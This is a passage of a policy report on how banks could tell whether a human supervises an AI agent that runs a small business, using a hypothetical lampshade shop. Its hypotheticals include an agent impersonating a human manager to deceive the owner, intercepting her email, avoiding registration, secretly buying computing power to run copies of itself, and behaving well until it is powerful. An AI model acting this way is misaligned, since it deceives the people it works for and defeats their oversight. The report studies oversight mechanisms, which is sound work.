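Liability can encourage supervision in larger firms even without such precise estimates, because they have lawyers whose job includes anticipating accidents. Chandrasekhar and colleagues recommend restricting agents' permissions, keeping logs, requiring human approval for some actions and testing whether an agent resists attempts to expand its authority. They note that good controls can also help a company show that it behaved responsibly if an agent misbehaves. A bank or hospital will probably take that advice, but a shop with one owner and no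 legal department may never see it.

The banks' warnings might reach Ruth, however. Black Enterprise reports that in November 2026 Ally Bank warned customers by email that AI services could misunderstand instructions or take unintended actions, causing significant losses. If Ruth reads such an email, she may revise her estimate and look at the complaints, but she may not see it if the agent reads her inbox for her.

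### How a bank monitors payments

Transaction monitoring does not depend on what Ruth expects. A bank starts from its profile of the customer. Suppose that Ruth told it to expect card receipts of about $15,000 a month and regular payments to half a dozen lampshade makers. The process then typically works as follows:

1. Software compares the account's activity with the profile, with similar businesses and with patterns common in crime, such as money that arrives and leaves within hours.
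2. If something crosses a threshold, the software raises an alert.
3. An analyst examines the alert and either closes it or opens an investigation.
4. If the bank suspects that transactions of $5,000 or more involve crime, or can find no lawful purpose for them, it must send FinCEN a suspicious activity report, usually within 30 days.

Transaction monitoring is valuable protection against an agent that steals. If Tern Hill suddenly sent $9,000 to a cryptocurrency exchange, the bank might ask about it without knowing whether a person or an agent had sent the money. This supports the defence that monitoring can catch bad conduct whoever directs it.

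Handing a shop to an agent might also leave traces. KPMG's *Your money, their agent* lists warning signs including activity around the clock, bursts of very small payments, transfers just below a threshold, and a quiet account that becomes extremely busy soon after it opens. KPMG also warns that agents can split activity into thousands of small steps, which strains thresholds set for human behaviour. Gorelov similarly writes in *Looking beyond KYC, banks now need to 'know your agent'* that an agent's constant automatic transfers could confuse systems built to spot abnormal human conduct.

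At Tern Hill, the agent might pay suppliers at three in the morning, try new suppliers more often and always pay on the day an invoice arrives. The agent would probably not change the kinds of business the shop pays, where its income comes from or roughly how much it spends on lampshades. Those facts matter more to a bank looking for crime.

The timing is also weaker evidence than it seems. Accounting software has long made scheduled payments at night for shops with attentive owners. Ruth connected her agent when she opened the account, so the bank's baseline for Tern Hill is the agent's behaviour. An established shop that changed hands might stand out for a few weeks, until the new pattern became normal.

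Suppose a bank nevertheless built an alert for agent-run businesses, and agents run 5,000 of its 100,000 small business customers. If the alert catches 60 percent of the agent-run businesses (3,000) but also flags 10 percent of the other 95,000 (9,500), only 24 percent of the 12,500 alerts would point to a business that an agent runs. Even in those cases, an analyst who investigated would usually find an honest owner and a lawful business, with nothing to report.

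Payments for the scorching lampshades are even harder to notice, since each one goes to a genuine lampshade maker. The payment firm is more likely than the bank to notice a problem, because it may see a rise in disputed charges if the forty customers complain to their card issuers. Ruth could then learn of the problem before a lawsuit, provided that the firm's message reached her and not only the agent. But the warning would come after the lampshades had scorched, and the payment records would not show the problem for customers who threw theirs away without complaining.

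An agent with aims of its own could exploit the same blind spot. An online shop has ordinary reasons to buy computing power, so paying a cloud provider $900 a month would look normal even if the agent were using the servers to run copies of itself. Monitoring would be more likely to catch larger or more unusual payments, so it would at least make it harder for the agent to move money quickly.

#### How useful the reports are

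US financial institutions filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year, by FinCEN's count. Far fewer lead to a visible response. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large American banks, surveyed 19 institutions that reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed roughly 640,000 reports, or one for every 25 alerts. At the median bank, law enforcement followed up on about 4 percent of the reports.

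The institute's members would like lighter reporting duties, so they have an interest in showing that many reports are useless. The figure also understates how much the police use the reports, since investigators can search FinCEN's database without contacting the bank, and a report that seems pointless today may help connect two suspects years later. These numbers show that monitoring gives investigators a lot of material, but they do not measure how much harm it stops in time, and they predate businesses like Tern Hill.

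KPMG says US anti-money-laundering duties have not changed for agents and advises firms to assume that existing rules apply. National Law Review reports that regulators have privately welcomed the banks' limits on outside agents and have indicated that the law on authorisation and liability may need clarifying. Clarifying it would help settle who pays for an unwanted transfer, but a bank could not tell from that alone whether Ruth is paying attention.

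Even a justified report might not prompt Ruth to start. Federal law forbids a bank to tell a customer that it has filed a suspicious activity report about her. The bank may still ask her about a particular payment or close the account, and either could alert her that something is wrong. But if it only files the report and keeps monitoring the account, Ruth learns nothing from the report, and the agent keeps running her shop.

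## Proposals for checking who decides

A bank would have to ask Ruth something new, or require something of her agent, to find out whether she is paying attention. Researchers and firms have proposed several ways to do this. Most would link the agent to a named person who is responsible for it, but only some would show whether that person makes any decisions.

Three versions of Ruth are useful for testing a proposal. The careful Ruth leaves the shop to the agent but reads the complaints every Friday and knows how to cut off its access. The absent Ruth has not logged in since the spring. The deceived Ruth believes that Martin Hale runs the shop from Lisbon. All three could truthfully give the same answers on today's bank form.

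### At least one liable human

In ACAMS Today, Knobel proposed that countries should not let anyone form a company or run a business without at least one human who is liable for it. He wanted the rule to last until countries can make AI agents obey the law, or at least deter them. It would work roughly like this:

1. A person proves in person, for instance at a police station or a bank, that a human is forming the company. Countries suspend online formation until they can tell real video from AI-generated video.
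2. The country may require this person to live there, so that its courts can reach them.
3. It may also require a licensed professional to confirm the person's presence, because a professional has something to lose by lying.
4. The person answers for the company if no other human is involved, or if the only other human is too remote from what it did.
5. Officials repeat the check whenever the company changes owners. Otherwise an agent could simply buy a company that somebody else had formed.

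The rule would work well against a company with no humans in it. It would also stop an older trick in which two companies own each other, so that no person appears in the ownership chain. But it would slow down honest founders, and the EU would have to change its law, which requires member states to offer online formation for at least private limited companies.

All three Ruths would pass. The deceived Ruth would go to the police station, show her passport and sign, and Martin would not need to be there. Knobel acknowledges that an agent could hire a nominee to appear in person, but replies that a human would then be involved, "even if only nominally". That gives a creditor somebody to sue, but it doesn't establish who makes the decisions.

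A rule that made Ruth liable out of her own savings might lead her to supervise more closely if she were merely absent, but it would not change her behavior if she were deceived, because she would see no risk.

### Counting whoever benefits

Knobel's other remedy, published by the Tax Justice Network, would widen the definition of a beneficial owner to include anyone who benefits from the company, especially financially. He reasons that people who use AI to run companies will still want the money. Suppose a man tells an AI system to make money, and it sets up a company in which he holds no shares. He would count as a beneficial owner if he received the gains, and a court could hold him liable for harm the company did. Registries would need to collect more than a passport, including details of the company's assets, bank accounts and dividends.

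The careful Ruth and the absent Ruth both keep the profits of Tern Hill, so applying this definition would only identify each of them again. It would be more useful in the case of the deceived Ruth, because Martin takes a share. If she had to say who receives the profits, she would name him, and the bank could try to verify him and trace his account. It might find a criminal or another money mule. If no human is behind Martin, the agent might spend its share on computing power, and the recipient would look like an ordinary supplier.

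The definition would also need a limit, because a human who is "in some way benefitting" could be an employee, a landlord or the owner of a software firm that charges a percentage of sales. A threshold such as 25 percent of profits would exclude most of them, but it would also give Martin a reason to stay below it by asking for 24 percent.

### Know Your Agent

Other proposals, grouped under the name Know Your Agent, would identify AI agents, the party behind them and the limits of their authority. Gorelov, of the Klaros Group, called for new rules to verify agents that use banking systems. Harry Varatharasan, an executive at ComplyCube, which sells identity checks, gives a valid reason for verifying agents in ITPro's *Your customers just gave a bot access to their wallet*. He writes that an agent's purchase can look normal on every signal a business monitors, even when the business does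 not know who authorised the agent or whether that authority still holds.

The fullest version comes from Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, who divides the check into five parts. The table applies them to Tern Hill.

| Part | Question | What Tern Hill's record might contain |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Who operates the agent, and who ultimately stands behind it? | Tern Hill LLC and Ruth Abney |
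| Capability | What can it technically do? | The model's version and its access to the shop, inbox and accounts |
| Authority | What may it do? | Pay lampshade makers up to $500 at a time |
| Provenance | How did a particular act come about? | The instruction, data and software commands behind the order to Calder Shades |
| Recourse | Who can stop, dispute or put right what it does? | Ruth, by revoking its access |

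The identity part mostly repeats what the bank already knows. The authority part would show how much Ruth has handed over, which the bank does not know now. Provenance is the most promising for telling the careful Ruth from the absent one. If the last human instruction behind any order dates from March, nobody may have been supervising since, or Ruth may have read the complaints and found nothing wrong. To distinguish the two, the record would have to include her visits as well as her instructions.

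Recourse depends on whether the bank can reach Ruth. An email address is little use if the agent reads her inbox. A phone number that the agent cannot answer or change would be better.

These proposals work poorly if nobody discloses that there is an agent. The agent playing Martin would use the password Ruth gave him and never register. Even if it did register, the entry might contain little useful information. Gong cites two studies of registries built on ERC-8004, a scheme for identifying AI agents on the Ethereum blockchain. One found that many entries were placeholders rather than working agents, and the other found little activity outside a small group. Those registries impose no duty on a company like Tern Hill, but the findings suggest that a register can have many entries and still provide little information.

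### Registering AI systems to a responsible person

*Law at the Speed of AI* describes a more elaborate register, in which every AI system has an entry tied to an identified legal person. A machine-readable document sets out what the system may do and which laws apply. Before each act that the document covers, software checks the act against the document, then allows it, refuses it or sends it to a responsible human, and records the result. An agent that creates other agents can pass on only the authority it already has.

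Tern Hill's document might let the agent reorder from existing suppliers, forbid it to sell anything but lighting, and refer every new supplier to Ruth. She would then see the $440 order to Calder, even though it is below a $500 limit. Software can easily apply a rule about new suppliers. A rule to sell only safe lampshades is much harder to apply, because it requires judgement and knowledge that the shades scorch. The proposal sends such questions to a separate program that interprets the text, or to a human.

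A "legal person" can be a company, so an entry naming only Tern Hill would add little. The proposal is stricter for the armed forces. Australia's defence department requires an identifiable Accountable Officer for each function that uses AI, and the register would record the officer and any transfer of responsibility. A business version could name Ruth and record when she handed over to Daniel. But a sole owner, unlike an officer, has no superiors who can ask what she has been doing.

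The paper proposes that organisations admit only registered agents. That would put pressure on the agent playing Martin to register or pass as human, and it would probably try to pass as human. The paper also says, as its authors' understanding and not as a measurement, that most organisations already have unapproved agents in use, often without the directors' knowledge. An owner could not register an agent she did not know about.

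### The A-corp

Arbel and colleagues would create a new kind of company for AI systems to run. They call it an algorithmic corporation, or A-corp. It would work as follows:

1. One or more humans form the A-corp and disclose that they own it. As with land, a later sale takes effect only once it is on the public record.
2. The A-corp receives a unique number. It can hold property, make contracts, sue and face lawsuits in its own name.
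3. The owner gives a private key to an AI "manager". The key is a secret code that the manager uses to sign acts on the company's behalf.
4. A national registry publishes the matching public key. Anybody can use it to check a signature without learning the secret code, much as a web browser checks that a site is genuine.
5. The manager can issue tokens to other AI systems. Each token permits only certain acts, up to a certain amount or until a certain date.
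6. A bank or supplier checks the signature and the token's limits against the registry, which should take milliseconds. An act outside the limits fails, like a card payment above the cardholder's limit.

If Tern Hill were an A-corp, its manager might give a buying agent a token that allows orders of up to $500 from lighting suppliers until the end of the month. The agent could then order forty shades for $440, and Calder would check the token and ship them. If the shades scorched, an investigator could trace the order to the token, the token to the manager's key, and the key to Tern Hill and Ruth.

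The A-corp must answer for every signed act. It could not argue that the buying agent had exceeded its authority, because the law would not recognise that agent as separate from the company.

#### Who would pay

Injured customers would first claim against the A-corp's own property. Arbel and colleagues would normally give the owners limited liability, partly to encourage people to use the new form. Under the usual exceptions, a court could still take Ruth's savings, for instance if she had given the company too little money or mixed its funds with her own. Arbel and colleagues want courts to apply these exceptions aggressively, and would accept unlimited liability if experience showed it was necessary. But they see little point in punishing an owner for harm she could not in practice have prevented.

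For that kind of harm, the proposal relies on the AI manager's incentives. An AI system needs money and computing power to pursue almost any goal, and a court can take both from an A-corp that breaks the law. A manager that plans ahead should therefore avoid causing harm and share its key only with systems whose goals match its own. Companies with careless managers would tend to run out of money.

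This prediction about how AI systems would behave depends on their expecting to get caught. The article considers the possibility that an A-corp would supply resources to a system that behaves well only until it is powerful enough to stop doing so. It argues that the authorities could see and confiscate those resources, and that a steady legal income would give the system more to lose. It also predicts that unregistered copies would have trouble buying computing power. These arguments assume that sellers check registration and that the authorities act before the money is gone.

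They probably also underestimate how many A-corps managers would create. They expect the costs of registering and funding each A-corp to stop managers from creating a new one for every agent, but Meow already advises its customers to create a new ordinary company for each agent.

#### Who would have to use it

The authors do not think a voluntary scheme would be enough. Accident victims never choose whom they deal with, dishonest agents can lie, and some businesses would prefer not to know. The authors would eventually require agents that do business with the public to register, and other businesses to check. A business that failed to check might share liability for any resulting harm. A lighter version would cover only higher-risk fields such as finance and health care, so it would probably not apply to a lampshade shop.

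A bank could see from an A-corp's legal type that AI systems run it, which no current type of company indicates. But the careful Ruth and the absent Ruth could both own an A-corp, and the registry would show no difference between them. Martin would ask the deceived Ruth to form an ordinary company, because she would guess at once that he was an AI if he asked for an A-corp. The bank would then have to detect the unregistered agent itself.

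### Asking about decisions directly

A bank could get some of the same information without a new kind of company by asking on its form which business decisions can take effect before a person approves them, such as choosing a supplier, changing a price or refusing a refund, and who reviews them afterwards. This would be more useful than asking whether the business uses AI, since almost any shop could say yes.

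From honest answers, the bank could tell an agent-run shop from one whose owner runs it. It could not reliably tell the careful Ruth from the absent one, who might exaggerate how often she reads the complaints. The deceived Ruth would write that Martin approves everything. Her answer would be wrong, but it would give the bank a name to check, which its present form does not collect.

A bank could go further by holding periodic interviews. The contracting programmes described earlier already interview owners, though for a different purpose. The bank could pick three recent payments, including the first one to Calder Shades, and ask why the company made them. It should accept an explanation from anyone who works there, so that a company with a competent human manager can pass.

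The careful Ruth might not know why the agent chose Calder, but she could describe the complaints since then and the limits she had set. The absent Ruth could do neither unless the agent coached her. The deceived Ruth might answer fluently because Martin explains everything to her. The interviewer would have to ask how she knows, whether she has met Martin, and whether he can come to the branch. A phone call with him would prove little, since Luna interviewed job applicants by phone.

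The last direct test requires a human to approve large or unusual acts. Gong would let an agent make small, routine payments alone but would stop it when it encountered a new trading partner, an unusual amount or a change in its own permissions. A serious anomaly would suspend its authority. Gong would also send a decision to a human when the agent reports low confidence, or when it reports suspiciously high confidence in an unclear situation, which may be a sign that somebody has manipulated the agent.

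A rule covering unusual payments is better than a simple spending limit because it would apply to the first order from Calder, whatever the price. To help with the scorched lampshades, the rule would also have to cover decisions not to pay, such as refusing ten refunds for the same product in a week. Like any log of payment approvals, the record could reveal that Ruth was absent, but not that she was deceived.

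### Cost, privacy and empty compliance

A declaration that an agent runs the business costs almost nothing, and it would make interviews affordable. At the invented bank, agents run 5,000 of the 100,000 small businesses. If 4,000 of those 5,000 declared this and no other business did, interviewing each of the 4,000 for half an hour once a year would take 2,000 hours, a little more than one employee's working year.

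The other 1,000 take much longer to find. If the bank interviewed one in fifty of the remaining 96,000 customers, it would spend 960 hours on 1,920 interviews and expect to reach about 20 of the undeclared companies, or one every 48 hours, even if every interview worked perfectly. A bank that interviewed only owners who declared an agent would spend its time on the most honest ones and miss these 1,000, including the deceived owners, who do not know that they have anything to declare.

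The costs of the proposals that rely on software are harder to estimate. A payment firm could fill in much of a Know Your Agent record automatically, but Ruth would probably have to pay somebody to write the machine-readable rules for her shop, or use a template. If thousands of shops used the same template, it would reveal little about any one owner. Large companies would find all of this easier because they could employ staff to manage agents' permissions.

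The proposals also differ in how much private information they expose. A benefit-based register would collect details of people's income, and a full record of an agent's actions could include customers' letters. The A-corp would reveal less in daily use, since a supplier would see a valid credential without necessarily learning who the owner is, much as a shop accepts a card while the issuing bank holds the cardholder's details. Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026) identifies a deeper conflict over agent identity between the privacy norms of internet culture and the banking system's need to identify people.

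Checks that require only one signature or click are the easiest to pass without overseeing the business. A passive owner can appear before an official, tick a box or approve a payment as easily as a careful one. Interviews are harder to pass for an owner who does not know the business, but they cost more and can embarrass an honest owner with a poor memory.

### The case against new checks

Ruth breaks no law by leaving her shop to an agent, and she may have good reasons to. The agent can answer a customer at midnight, and without it she might have no time to run a shop. Gong thinks approving every action by hand is unrealistic, and wants to increase the number of things people can safely delegate.

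A bank would also have to decide how to use what it learned. Closing the absent Ruth's account would punish her for lawful behaviour, while recording her answer without acting on it would protect nobody. Inspecting products for safety is not a bank's job either, and a safety regulator could order a recall of the scorching lampshades regardless of who picked the supplier. On this view, a bank should look for fraud and money laundering in the payments and leave the management of the shop to its owner.

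New checks might even leave banks knowing less. If declaring an agent leads to interviews and delays, some owners will say nothing and share their passwords, as the October reports suggest many bank customers already do.

These objections are convincing against requiring every owner to prove she makes the decisions. They are weaker for a deceived owner like Ruth, who never chose to delegate to an AI agent and would probably want to know. Judging a company only by its payments also works badly against an agent that behaves normally until it moves the money. A bank could address both problems without restricting delegation, for instance by calling Ruth once a year on a number the agent does not control and telling her in plain words what her company has been paying for.

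### What governments have adopted or considered

A few governments have adopted parts of these ideas for other purposes. Colombia's definition of beneficial ownership includes benefits such as the right to receive dividends, according to the Tax Justice Network. Wyoming and Tennessee recognise organisations governed by an algorithm, which Arbel and colleagues regard as a modest step away from the A-corp. But both states wrote those laws for blockchain projects, many of which value the anonymity that an A-corp is meant to prevent.

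Britain has gone furthest in consulting on payments by agents. Payment Expert (2026) reports that in March the Financial Conduct Authority named these payments as a current policy question in a formal priorities document for the first time, but changed no rules. British law requires a customer's explicit consent to a payment, and it is unclear how this applies when an agent acts alone. HM Treasury has since consulted on wider reform in *Modernising payment services regulation*. Its separate plan for AI in finance gives "high" priority to a "trust framework" for payments by agents, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

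According to a summary in Shaping Tomorrow's *Know Your Agent* (2026), Bank of England staff asked in May 2026 whether a central authority should require AI agents to have an identity or leave the matter to payment networks. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally, has consulted on how financial firms should adopt AI, including agents. One respondent, Stephen T, objected that the board's report did not fully address how a bank should connect an outside agent to an accountable party.

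These efforts mainly concern consent, identity and the safe use of AI. No regulator appears to have proposed that banks ask owners whether an agent runs their company, or interview them about its decisions.

| Proposal | What it shows about a passive owner | What it shows about a deceived owner | Official action |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one liable human | That she exists and can answer for the company | The same, and nothing about Martin | No AI-specific rule found |
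| Beneficial owner includes whoever benefits | That she receives the profits | Possibly who else receives them | Colombia uses benefits in its definition |
| Know Your Agent | What she lets the agent do, and perhaps how often she steps in | Little, unless somebody discloses the agent | British officials are considering agent identity |
| Register of AI systems | Who is responsible for the agent | Little, if the agent passes as human | Australia's defence department names officers for its own AI |
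| A-corp | That AI systems run the company | Little, because Martin would choose an ordinary company | Wyoming and Tennessee recognise a distant relative |
| Declaration | That an agent makes decisions, if she says so | A false answer that may name Martin | None found |
| Interviews | Whether she knows the business | Possibly that she has never met Martin | Existing contracting programmes only |
| Approval of unusual acts | Whether she responds and asks questions | That she approves, not whom she believes she is dealing with | Britain is reviewing its payment rules, including for agents |
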